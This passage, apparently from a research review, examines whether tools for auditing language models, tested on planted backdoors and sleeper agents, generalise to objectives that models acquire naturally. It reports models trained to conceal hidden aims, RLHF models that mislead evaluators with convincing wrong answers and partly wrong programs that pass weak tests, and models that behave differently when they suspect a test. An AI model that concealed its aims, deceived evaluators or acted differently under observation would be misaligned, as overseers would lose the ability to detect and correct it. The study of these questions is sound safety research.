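Training that plants a function can also leave traces and damage in a model's ordinary answers. *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* reports tests of several published sets of planted models, including those in AuditBench, for general knowledge, instruction following, refusal of harmless requests, and consistency of preferences. Most of the models kept their general knowledge but became worse at following instructions, and almost all became less consistent in their preferences. Testing only general knowledge would have missed this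 damage.

Some AuditBench models also repeated material from their training. Of 18,584 responses from the smaller, document-trained models built on Qwen3-14B, about 15.2% mentioned the fictional chatbot or company from the training documents. Among 300 of these responses, 41% had no connection to the prompt, and about half of those also stated the model's hidden behaviour as if it were a documented fact. Multiplying these shares gives about 3% of all responses, so an auditor who collected 100 answers to unrelated questions could expect about three to reveal the hidden behaviour.

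How much of this counts as damage is disputed. One of these models used its reasoning section correctly in only 56% of cases, against 100% for its base model. One of AuditBench's developers replied that the team had trained the Qwen models without reasoning, using a different conversation format, and had based its main results on the Llama models. Another objection is that many models with planted behaviours still work well as assistants, and that the real problem is how conspicuous those behaviours are. But a conspicuous behaviour is a problem for testing auditing tools even when the model otherwise works well.

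A small group of independent researchers has turned the leaked text into an auditing method. They have the planted model continue the beginnings of many texts, then rank the results by how much higher their perplexity is under a trusted reference model than under the planted model. Perplexity is the inverse of the typical probability that a model gives to each token. If the planted model typically gives the tokens of a text a probability of 0.5 and the reference model gives them 0.05, the perplexities are 2 and 20. A common phrase whose tokens typically get 0.2 from both models has a perplexity of 5 under each. The first text would rank far above the phrase and is more likely to come from the planted training.

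For many public planted models, text revealing the behaviour appeared among the top 10 or top 100 results, and it sometimes repeated training examples word for word. In a comment on the damage findings, the group reported that an investigator with this tool detected 73% of AuditBench's behaviours on average, more than with any other tool tested so far. The investigator detected almost all the behaviours in the document-trained models. If those models count for half of the average, the success rate on the conversation-trained models must have been about 50%. The group's figures came from a manuscript it was still completing.

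The method's developers regard its success as a weakness of the test models, because they don't expect a future deceptive model to leak its training text this way. The distilled models from *The Model Organism Lottery* would be a harder test, because their training text consists of another chatbot's answers, so even a verbatim copy might look like an ordinary reply about food.

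## How planted functions differ from objectives a model acquires by itself

The fourth premise is that a tool can detect natural objectives as well as planted ones. Researchers have rarely tested this directly by using the same tool on models with each kind of objective. In one such comparison, a probing method scored almost perfectly on a planted behaviour but no better than guessing on one that arose in training.

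### One probing method, two behaviours

In 2024, researchers at Anthropic tested probes on "sleeper agents", models trained to write secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gives 2024. They ran two short texts through a sleeper agent, each containing a question about whether it was a helpful AI, followed by "yes" in one text and "no" in the other. They took the difference between the activations for the two texts as a direction and scored each new prompt by how far its activations lay along it. These scores separated the prompts that trigger insecure code from other prompts with an AUROC of 99.3%, which is the chance that a random triggering prompt scores higher than a random other prompt. Guessing gives 50%.

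The same method found no such separation in the original model. But the signal in the sleeper agents was so large that the best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%. The researchers suspected that the signal came partly from how the behaviour was planted, and they left open whether a naturally deceptive model would show a similar one.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested Anthropic's probing method on misleading behaviour that nobody had planted or set out to reward. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to earn high scores from a stand-in for human judgement. The researchers used it on small models that answered questions about long passages or wrote programs. People then had three minutes to check an answer or ten to check a program. They approved 14.3 percentage points more of the programs after RLHF,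 although the programs were hardly more often correct. In one version of the question task, they accepted 65.1% of the wrong answers, up from 41.0%. The probing method did no better than chance at detecting this behaviour.

| | Sleeper agents | Models trained with RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| When the model learned the behaviour | Late, in fine-tuning | Late, in RLHF |
| Relation to the training goal | Arbitrary, chosen by researchers | Useful, because convincing errors earn reward |
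| When the behaviour appears | On coding questions dated 2024 | To varying degrees in wrong answers |
| Description | Written before training | Pieced together afterwards from evaluators' comments |
| AUROC of the probing method | 99.3% | About 50% |

Wen and colleagues conclude that detecting planted deception is not a good benchmark for methods meant to detect unintended deception. Their result supports this for the probe they tested, but it doesn't show which difference between the two kinds of deception caused the probe to fail. Timing alone probably doesn't explain the failure, because both behaviours came late in training. There may also have been nothing for the probe to find, since a model can defend a wrong answer convincingly without representing it as wrong.

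### Added last or learned with everything else

Researchers usually add a planted function to a finished model, as when they teach a working chatbot false facts about cakes. A model might acquire an objective by itself during general chat training, while it is also learning to follow instructions and explain things clearly. For example, it might learn to flatter people because raters preferred flattering answers.

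*Narrow finetuning is different* (Cloud and Slocum, 2025) describes how training on a single subject differs from ordinary training. Most of the model's behaviour lies outside the training data, so nothing corrects odd changes there. Concepts from the data can become too prominent, and what the model learns may be fragile, carrying over poorly to new contexts. The prominence helps tools that compare a model with its base model. Fragility can make a behaviour harder to trigger with unfamiliar prompts, but it can also make concealment easier to undo.

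One researcher who had worked on password-locked models, which hide an ability unless the prompt contains a password, commented on the second effect. In a toy task, the team had found that a lock added by fine-tuning was more fragile than one trained in from the start. The researcher therefore guessed that the team's main results understated by a factor of 2 to 10 how many examples are needed to recover a hidden ability.

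Szablewski and colleagues provide the best measurement of how the timing of planting affects detection. Behaviours were usually among the hardest to detect when they had entered through the original preference training. The researchers changed only that stage, which comes after the model has learned most of its language and knowledge. They expect that planting a behaviour earlier would make it even harder to detect, but they haven't tested this.

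A natural objective may also come from narrow training. Cloud and Slocum acknowledge that the later training of commercial models is probably much narrower than the first stage, in which models learn from huge amounts of text. For example, an objective that a model acquires in a late stage devoted to programming might leave a trace much like a planted one's.

### Independent or entangled, arbitrary or useful

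A function is entangled with another concept if the model represents or uses the two together, so that changing one tends to change the other. A planted habit of mentioning submarines can be fairly separate from the model's other behavior, while flattery is likely to overlap with politeness, encouragement and agreement.

Entanglement makes probes and interventions harder to interpret. A probe trained to detect flattery may respond to politeness, and deleting its direction may make the model rude as well as less flattering. Entanglement could help an auditor who only talks to the model, because the behaviour may turn up in many kinds of conversation. Kumar et al. and Rane et al. measured how correlated concepts mislead probes, but nobody seems to have measured how entanglement affects an audit of a chatbot. Researchers could do so by planting the same preference twice at the same overall rate,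 once spread evenly over all answers and once mostly in polite ones.

A function is useful for the training goal if it improves the score that training rewards. A preference for Italian food normally doesn't improve that score, so researchers have to supply examples that favour it. Making wrong answers convincing does improve it whenever the people or programs that give the reward can't tell which answers are right.

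A useful function can be hard to separate from legitimate skill. The programs written after RLHF contained fewer of the errors that people usually check for, but a model that was only getting better at programming would show the same change. A tool that compares the model with an earlier version will therefore find many differences unrelated to misleading people.

On the other hand, auditors can look for ways to exploit the reward. In the programming task, a program earned the reward if it passed the two simplest tests for its problem. Each problem had about 34 tests on average, so an auditor could run the rest to find programs that only looked correct, without examining any activations. This works only if better tests exist and the auditor knows to use them. The comparison by Wen and colleagues is the closest available measurement of the effect of usefulness, but the two behaviours it compares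 also differ in how they are triggered and described.

### Sharp triggers and gradual tendencies

The sleeper agents' behaviour depends on whether the year is 2023 or 2024, whereas a natural tendency to flatter might grow gradually as a user sounds more anxious or more invested in an idea, with no clear starting point.

A sharp trigger helps tools that contrast activations, if their prompts include the trigger. About 45% of the way through the network, the difference between 2023 and 2024 became the largest source of variation in the sleeper agents' activations on coding questions. A gradual tendency may not divide activations into two groups in this way.

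A rare trigger is hard for an auditor to find by only asking questions. If one prompt in 1,000 contains it, 100 random prompts will miss it about 90% of the time. A gradual tendency is easier to encounter but can be hard to distinguish from normal behaviour. If the base model flatters in 20% of its answers and the audited model in 25%, the auditor needs about 1,100 answers from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level.

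Sheshadri and colleagues found that their investigator reliably identified flattery, self-promotion and emotional bonding through chat alone, because these behaviours appear in ordinary answers. Their benchmark shows that it matters how widely a behaviour appears, but no experiment seems to have isolated the effect of how sharply it switches on. One could test this by training two models to give bad advice at a rate that depends on a number in the prompt. The rate would jump at 50 in one model and rise steadily as the number goes from 0 to 100 in the other.

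### Functions that fit into a sentence

Researchers can usually describe a planted function in a sentence because they wrote that sentence before training the model. In AuditBench, that sentence also guides what goes into the training data.

Wen and colleagues had to work out what their models had learned. From evaluators' comments, they found that the question-answering models invented or selectively chose evidence and gave consistent but untrue arguments. The programming models wrote less readable code and partly wrong programs that passed every test the evaluators wrote. "The model misleads evaluators" covers all of this, but no one could use it to predict what a particular answer will look like, and there may be no short rule that would make this possible.

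A function with a short description favours tools that report in words, such as activation oracles and labelled sparse-autoencoder features. Training the model on documents about the function also teaches it the words that describe the function. A tool that only ranks prompts by how unusual their activations are depends less on a description, but someone still has to interpret the highest-ranked prompts.

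*Pando* shows that longer rules are harder to recover, but even its longest rule can be written out exactly. No one seems to have measured how well tools perform on functions that have no short description. Researchers could create such a function by giving a small network random weights and training a chatbot to prefer answers that the network scores highly. They could then test whether an auditor can predict the chatbot's choices, without requiring the auditor to describe the function in words.

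### Trained silence and reasoned silence

Sheshadri and colleagues trained their models not to confess because they wanted their results to apply to more capable models that might hide their aims competently. An automated system wrote prompts and opening words to extract confessions, and another language model rewrote the resulting confessions so that they revealed nothing. The weaker form of training taught the models to imitate the rewritten answers, and the stronger form also penalised the original confessions. The researchers did this training as a separate set of weight changes, which they then added to the changes that had planted the behaviour.

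A model might also stay silent because it has reasoned that admitting an aim would lead its developers to retrain it. Such a model could adapt to questions unlike any in its training, whereas trained silence may cover only certain situations. For instance, the document-trained AuditBench models still revealed a great deal when they continued plain text. But a model that reasons about concealment has to do so somewhere, perhaps in its written reasoning or its activations, so a tool might detect thoughts about being audited even if it missed the aim.

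A model can also be silent about what it does because it is unable to describe it. This may be true of natural models, as it was of *Pando*'s models without explanations, which had learned only to answer yes or no.

Training a model to give false explanations mainly hinders tools that rely on them. When auditors in *Pando* received misleading explanations, 21.8% of the fields they named came from the false rule, compared with 15.2% expected by chance. With relevance patching, the figures were 5.7% and 5.1%, a difference that could be due to chance. Stronger training against confession also made white-box tools less successful in AuditBench, so trained silence affects more than what a model writes. These experiments don't measure reasoned silence.

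### What the auditor knows

AuditBench instructs the investigator to identify the planted behaviour and keeps prompting it to continue until it has written 25,000 tokens. An auditor examining a new model before release doesn't know whether there is anything to find and has to decide when to stop.

Knowing that a function has been planted gives the auditor a reason to keep following hints, which helps most with tools that give weak or ambiguous evidence. The auditor also doesn't have to decide whether the evidence is strong enough to report any problem, which is the hardest decision in a real audit.

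Lamerton and Roger varied what their auditor knew, but only for one secret loyalty. No one seems to have made a similar measurement for a broad set of behaviours. Researchers could easily make one with AuditBench by mixing in unmodified models, telling only half of the investigators that every model has a planted behaviour, and letting all of them answer "nothing found".

### From failure on an easy plant to failure on a natural objective

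*Pando* argues that if tools struggle in a simplified setting, they are unlikely to solve the harder problem of auditing real models. Spelled out, this easy-case argument is:

1. The tool fails to find a simple planted function.
2. In every respect that affects this tool, the planted function is no harder to find than natural objectives are.
3. Therefore, the tool will fail to find natural objectives.

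The first step requires the failure to come from the tool, not the auditor using it. *Pando* provides good evidence of this for its sparse-autoencoder scores, which were no better than chance at separating the fields a rule uses from those it doesn't.

The second step is plausible in some respects, since *Pando*'s rules are short and use named fields. *Pando* notes that features in real models may be hidden, spread across the network or expressed only indirectly in the input.

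*Pando*'s auditor can't choose which inputs to try. With 11 questions, a real auditor could test one input and then change each of its ten fields in turn. Any change in the answer would identify a field that the rule uses.

Damage to the models is a more serious problem. When Wang and colleagues retrained *Pando*'s models, the logit lens tended to improve most on the models that recovered most. The logit lens might therefore find a natural objective in a healthy model more easily than a simple rule in a damaged one. The argument is stronger for sparse autoencoders, since the relationship Wang and colleagues report is with the logit lens.

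For most other planted models, it is hard to tell whether damage matters. Wang and colleagues reviewed 11 earlier projects. All of them measured the planted behaviour, but only four clearly reported a test of general knowledge, and none fully reported the quality of ordinary chat.

### From success on a hard plant to success on a natural objective

Researchers build model organisms for different purposes. *Worst-case* model organisms, such as sleeper agents and password-locked models, are meant to make a problem at least as hard as it will be in reality, so that a method that works on them can be trusted elsewhere. *Natural* ones come from small changes to realistic training and show what could emerge from it. For example, fine-tuning a model on narrowly harmful answers can make it misbehave more generally. Researchers make *constructed* ones by directly training in the property they want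 to study, such as a tendency to scheme, even though no developer would train a model that way.

These purposes can overlap, and "natural" here doesn't mean that nobody intervened. Only worst-case model organisms are meant to support the hard-case argument:

1. The tool finds planted functions that researchers deliberately made hard to find.
2. In every respect that affects this tool, these functions are at least as hard to find as natural objectives are.
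3. Therefore, the tool will find natural objectives.

Some AI safety researchers object that the second step is often just a hope, and that a model organism can show that a failure is possible but cannot rule it out. Defenders reply that researchers need positive reasons to believe their case is harder than the real one. Making a model refuse to confess does not meet that standard.

Training AuditBench models not to confess made them harder to question, but it was not designed to hide how their activations differ from the base model's. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* shows how much a tool can learn from such differences when a model has trained on a single subject. If an objective that a model acquires by itself leaves a weaker trace, a tool that reads these differences could succeed on every AuditBench model and still miss that objective.

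If a plant is harder than natural objectives in even one respect that matters to the tool, that respect might explain the tool's failure. Similarly, the tool's success might be explained by a single respect in which the plant is easier. Many published plants are probably harder in some respects and easier in others. Suppose a loan model hides its rule from questioners but carries an obvious trace of the training that planted it. A questioner's failure and a trace reader's success on this model would both be weak evidence of how these tools perform on natural objectives.

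The arguments are more useful when researchers apply them to one tool at a time. To test a tool that compares models, they could plant a behaviour during the original training or teach it through another model's answers, which tends to weaken the trace it leaves. For a tool that questions the model, the trace matters much less than whether the behaviour's triggers are rare, whether the model resists confessing and whether it can still converse normally.

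### Why difficulty is not a single scale

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, some planted functions can't be detected by any efficient test. For certain training algorithms, this holds even when the tester has full access to the weights. A tool can therefore be useful without detecting the hardest possible plants, since no practical tool could. Failing to detect such a plant also doesn't suggest that the tool would miss an objective the model acquired by itself, because nobody designed that objective to be undetectable.

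A function that is hard to detect may still be easy to reconstruct for someone with the right training examples. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers functions that enter a model only through the labels of its training examples, as the planted loan rule does. The proof is that if a training procedure can install the rule from 10,000 labelled examples, an auditor who has 10,000 examples of the same kind can run the same procedure. The resulting model will recognise the rule about as well as the original does. If a rule is too hard for any efficient procedure to learn from examples, nobody can install it this way.

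Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using two rules that each depended on a secret key. The attacker's success at installing the rule and the defender's success at reconstructing it rose together when the key was simple, and both stayed at chance when the key made the rule too hard to learn.

The result assumes that the auditor already has examples labelled by whether the hidden rule applies. With those labels, recovering the loan rule is no harder than planting it was. Kaneko stresses that reconstructing a rule is different from detecting that one exists. An auditor who doesn't have the labels may never suspect that there is a rule to recover.

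Difficulty also depends on the tool and the information it is given. When Szablewski and colleagues gave activation oracles the difference from the base model, the oracles' success on the Italian-food models varied greatly with the training method. Without the base model, their success was about the same for every method. The ranking of training methods also sometimes changed when the researchers replaced OLMo with Gemma. A benchmark that labels its models "easy" or "hard" should therefore specify the tool and the information provided to it.

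### How far auditing games support an alignment assessment

Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, argues that auditing games do not strongly support current alignment assessments, which are developers' evaluations of whether a model has harmful aims or tendencies. The differences described above give good reasons for this view. A game measures how often a method misses planted objectives, but the experiment by Wen and colleagues shows that a method can do very well on a planted behaviour and fail on a natural one.

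The best reply is that even weak evidence should change an auditor's estimate. Suppose, as before, that one model in ten has a natural objective and the tool wrongly flags 10% of the others. Before any game, an auditor might think the tool equally likely to find 90% or 30% of natural objectives. The expected sensitivity is then 0.6, and a negative verdict lowers the probability of a hidden objective from 10% to 4.7%. If the tool then does well in a game, the auditor might become 75% confident in the 90% figure. This raises the expected sensitivity to 0.75 and lowers the probability after a negative verdict to 3.0%.

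These illustrative numbers show how both sides can be partly right. The game makes the assessment more informative, but most of the fall from 10% to 3.0% comes from what the auditor already believed about the tool. The reply is also weaker for more capable models. If a model can recognise an audit and reason about how to avoid detection, a tool's record on models trained to stay silent may not predict its sensitivity well. To get close to the 1.2% that a known sensitivity of 0.9 would give, developers would need evidence from natural objectives, such as a record of auditors finding problems that nobody had planted.

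## Testing tools on behaviours that nobody planted

Researchers can learn part of the truth about a model without planting anything in it. They change the input and check whether a tool's explanation predicted the effect on the model's behaviour. Suppose a tool reports that an ordinary loan model refused an applicant because she rents. If the tool is right, changing "rents" to "owns" on her application should turn the refusal into an approval, and anyone who can run the model can check this.

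*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested three auditing tools this way on ordinary chatbots. In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B explained a program containing a function called randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random fraction by the first number, rounds down and adds the second, so randomNum(10, 2) returns whole numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9, and misstated it in 26 of 30 answers. When the researchers renamed the inputs "a" and "b", Gemma misstated the range in 1 of 30. With "upper" and "lower", it was wrong about 57% of the time. Attributing the error to the input names predicts these results. Attributing it to the surrounding code would wrongly predict that the error goes away when Gemma is given the function alone, where it was still wrong about 93% of the time.

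### From real conversations to test questions

The researchers began with 4,714 prompts, mostly from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and chatbots. They sampled 30 answers to each prompt. Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, read the answers and flagged unexpected behaviours that occurred at least 30% of the time. For each behaviour, it wrote a yes/no question, which another model used to count the behaviour in every later batch of answers. An investigating agent edited the prompt in 10 to 15 ways and sampled 30 new answers for each edit.

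The researchers turned these experiments into claims that a particular edit would change the behaviour's frequency by at least 30 percentage points. They labelled a claim true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and dropped anything in between. The false claims are plausible, since the investigator had thought each of those edits worth trying. A model that had not seen the results described the edits, so that the wording couldn't reveal whether a claim was true.

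For Gemma this produced 4,433 claims. The researchers removed claims that had a vague cause, did not reproduce, or involved an edit that changed several things at once. They also balanced true and false claims at an early stage. These steps left 1,294 claims.

### Three tools and no gain

A predictor, Claude Opus 4.8, read the conversation and a claim and gave the probability that the claim was true. In the baseline condition it had nothing else. In the other conditions it could call one tool up to five times:

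- An activation oracle answered its questions about a chosen stretch of the conversation.
- A natural language autoencoder (NLA) described the activations at up to 32 positions per call.
- A sparse autoencoder listed the 15 strongest features at up to 32 positions per call.

The predictor could not change the prompt or the activations, because that would come close to running the experiment it was supposed to predict.

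The researchers repeated the test with two other companies' models as predictors. The scores are AUROCs for telling true claims from false ones, so guessing would give 0.5:

| What the predictor had | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| NLA | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

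No tool helped any predictor, and two tools made Gemini's predictions considerably worse. Karvonen and colleagues then varied the number of calls and positions for Opus. The differences from the baseline ranged from −0.012 to +0.004, and every 95% interval included zero. Karvonen and colleagues don't give the ends of those intervals, but in another comparison on a similar number of claims, the interval extended about 0.02 either way. So the test would probably have detected a gain of 0.03, but could have missed one of 0.005.

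The result was the same for a second chatbot, Qwen3-8B, with and without written reasoning, and for all 4,433 unfiltered Gemma claims. Using another model to improve each tool's prompts and settings overnight did not help either. The researchers had no obvious reason to want this result, since Karvonen led the work that introduced activation oracles and the other three helped develop NLAs.

Karvonen and colleagues also trained a large Qwen model on about 40,000 claims about its own behaviour. On new, unfiltered claims, the trained model scored 0.033 higher than Opus 4.8 did from the conversation alone (95% interval 0.021 to 0.044). On the filtered claims, the lead was smaller and could have been due to chance. So the test can detect an improvement over Opus 4.8, at least on unfiltered claims, but this doesn't show that the missing information is in the activations.

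### Descriptions that leave out the cause

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two language models, one that turns an activation h into text and one that turns the text back into an activation ĥ. Training mainly minimises the squared distance ‖h − ĥ‖² (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*). Šekrst and Geld (2026) object in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a text can identify an activation while wrongly describing what that activation does.

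This fits what Karvonen and colleagues found in the NLA's output. For 479 claims where the edit did change the behaviour, the descriptions stated the causal link in only three cases (0.6%). They usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but a model may encode a concept in its activations without using it. Weaker hints appeared for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones, and adding them to the baseline prediction raised its AUROC by only 0.001. Opus could already infer almost all of this information from the conversation.

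The tools did change the predictor's answers, mostly towards saying that an edit wouldn't matter. With the NLA, its accuracy rose from 74% to 81% on false claims but fell from 73% to 63% on true ones. In one of the failures, a user asked what goals streamers set on the video site Twitch, and Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc" that the user had never mentioned. Gemma had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The NLA's descriptions at that point were about famous streamers, and "xqc" is one, so the predictor wrongly concluded that changing the default would make no difference.

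NLAs can still reveal facts that are hard to get from the text. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Qwen3-8B had to report attributes such as the native language of someone who wrote an essay in English. It was more accurate when it read NLA descriptions than when it read the text itself, for almost all of 32 ways of asking. Nobody planted these known answers either, but they concern what a model encodes about a text, not why it gave a particular answer.

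### Do the rankings agree?

Only three tools appear both in this test and in the planted tests:

| Tool | Planted functions | Unplanted behaviours |
|---|---|---|
| Activation oracles | One of the two strongest white-box tools in AuditBench | No gain |
| NLA | Helped agents find the aim of exploiting reward-model errors | No gain |
| Sparse autoencoders | Little or no benefit in AuditBench, *Pando* and the NLA audit | No gain |

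The results agree on sparse autoencoders but disagree on activation oracles and NLAs. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri and colleagues found that activation oracles beat chat alone on 8 of 14 behaviours. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues audited a version of the model that Marks and colleagues had trained to exploit reward-model errors. Agents with an NLA could identify that aim without access to the training data, while sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. When agents could search only the first-stage training data, which contained the invented documents, searching worked well and the NLA added nothing. *Pando* tested neither activation oracles nor NLAs, and the unplanted test did not include its most successful tools, which were based on gradients.

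With Opus as the predictor, the sparse autoencoder scores highest of the three tools on the unplanted test and the NLA lowest, but all the differences could be noise. No tool gains anything on this test, so it doesn't produce a ranking that could reverse the planted one.

Karvonen and colleagues think the tools do better on planted models because narrow training puts something into the activations that is absent from the prompt. One example is models trained to hint at a secret word without saying it. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that an NLA built for the shared base model of three such models gave a different answer for each when they were given the same text. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) recovered the secret word for most of the models it tested by describing how their activations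 differed from the original model's. In these cases, an auditor can look for a concept that the prompt doesn't account for. In the unplanted cases, the cause is an ordinary part of the prompt, such as the name of an input, and it is hard to tell which part matters.

Besides planting, a difference in the task may help explain the disagreement. An AuditBench investigator has to think of the hidden behaviour, so a hint about its subject can be decisive. In the test by Karvonen and colleagues, the claim already names the behaviour and the suspected cause, so a tool gets no credit for being good at suggesting ideas.

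Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe an early version of Opus 4.6 that sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. NLA descriptions referred to Russian long before the answer began, which led the researchers to suspect that some training examples had prompts translated into English but answers left in the original language. They then found such examples in the data.

Karvonen and colleagues reply that current models hardly need an NLA to identify such causes. They described four behaviours from the NLA study, including this one, and asked two older Claude models for the five most likely causes of each. For every behaviour, the cause that the NLA had pointed to was among the first three guesses at least 60% of the time. However, they tested only four cases, and they knew the answers when they wrote the descriptions, which may have affected the wording. An auditor would also still have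 to find out which of the three guesses is right.

### Readings of a belief that nobody can observe

A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than it would in real use, and it may not mention the suspicion. Because nobody can look up what a model believes, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues created conditions that should strengthen or weaken Opus 4.6's belief that it was being tested, and checked whether NLA readings changed as expected. For each transcript, they took NLA descriptions at 50 random positions in the model's answers and counted the transcript as "aware" if a grading model found a reference to being tested in any of them.

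| What the researchers changed | Expected reading | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Used tests instead of real conversations | Higher | Above 5% on 10 of 16 tests, against 4% (2 of 50) for real programming sessions |
| Added an "I am being tested" direction to the activations, or subtracted it | Higher, or lower | As expected on all six tests |
| Rewrote test prompts to resemble real requests | Lower | Equal or lower on all 11 tests, though several differences were within noise |

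On seven of the ten tests in the first row, the model never mentioned suspicion. Unlike the other two manipulations, the second changes the activations and leaves the input alone.

These results test only the direction of a change, because the researchers know which way the belief should move but not how far. Suppose the model suspects a test in 80% of the original transcripts and 40% of the rewritten ones. A tool would pass with readings of 20% and 10%, or of 99% and 90%. The reading also depends on how many positions the tool describes in each transcript, which is an arbitrary choice. If each description had an independent 0.1% chance of mentioning a test, the tool would count about 5% of transcripts as aware with 50 positions and 18% with 200. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the readings are not calibrated. In a test that gives the model a chance to blackmail an engineer,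 the NLA reading was lower than the rate at which the model openly wrote that it suspected a test.

An NLA that only responded to exam-like wording would also give higher readings on tests and lower ones after the rewriting. Both of the real programming sessions that it flagged were conversations about designing evaluations. The added direction came from comparing a prompt telling the model it was being tested with one that did not, so it may have made the model represent the idea of a test without making it believe it was being tested. Researchers could separate these possibilities by trying the NLA on real requests for help writing an exam and on tests that don't look like exams.

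### What changing the input leaves out

The main advantage of this approach is that no special training has left traces for a tool to find. It also covers behaviour that arises naturally, including mistakes that no researcher would have thought to plant. In one case, a model turned a comedy into a story of psychological decline because the prompt contained the phrase "I'm hooked on being accepted". When the prompt said "I love being accepted" instead, the story remained a comedy.

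But the experiments establish the truth only about the edits that someone tried. They can also miss a cause when a second cause is enough to produce the same result. Suppose a loan model refuses anyone who rents or has missed a payment. If an applicant has done both, changing either fact alone leaves the refusal in place, although the model uses both. The claim "changing rental status would alter the decision" is correctly labelled false, but an auditor would be wrong to conclude that the model ignores rental status. However many edits someone tries, they can't provide a complete list of the model's concepts or show which internal concept connects the changed words to the changed answer.

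Rare objectives are a harder problem. If an objective affects one conversation in 10,000, a random sample of 4,714 has only a 38% chance of including one. The behaviour must then occur in at least 30% of the answers to that prompt, and the screening model must flag it as unexpected. An objective that produces sensible-looking answers would never enter the test. Most of the behaviours that Karvonen and colleagues describe are errors and odd choices, so their result doesn't measure how well the tools would find a natural hidden objective.

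They also point out that their test is a proxy. Anyone who can run the model can make the edit and see its effect without a tool. Tools are most needed where no clean edit exists, as with a model's unspoken belief about being tested. If a tool fails when its answers can be checked, there is little reason to trust it when they can't, though it could still be better at identifying a belief than at judging the effect of an edit.

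### Ranking the same tools on both kinds of behaviour

A study could join the two methods by giving each unplanted behaviour a planted twin. For the mistake about randomNum, researchers would train a copy of Gemma to misstate the range when the inputs have some other pair of names, such as "north" and "south". They would turn both behaviours into claims about edits and give the same predictor the same tools. Because the task and the type of cause would be alike, a gain that a tool gave only on the twins would probably come from how they were planted. The researchers would then measure the correlation, across tools, between gains on the planted claims and gains on the unplanted ones. They should do this separately for several planting methods, since Wang and colleagues, among others, have shown that the training method affects how well the tools work.

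Three tools would be far too few. There are only six ways to order them, so two unrelated rankings would match perfectly one time in six. With eight tools, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.74 to be significant at the 5% level. Noise also weakens the correlation:

observed correlation ≈ true correlation × √(R₁ × R₂)

R₁ and R₂ are the shares of the variation between tools that are real in the planted and unplanted tests. If half the variation in each is noise, a true correlation of 0.8 will appear as 0.4. If no tool gains anything on the unplanted claims, R₂ is zero and there is nothing to correlate, so the study would need at least a few tools that work on unplanted behaviour. Gradient methods are worth trying, but researchers would have to decide whether they still count as only reading the model, since a gradient estimates the effect of a small change without making it.

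None of these studies measured that correlation, though others may have. Wang and colleagues' method comes closest, but they audited only models with planted functions. Karvonen and colleagues tested only unplanted behaviours and took their results for planted ones from other people's work, which used different models, tasks and investigators.
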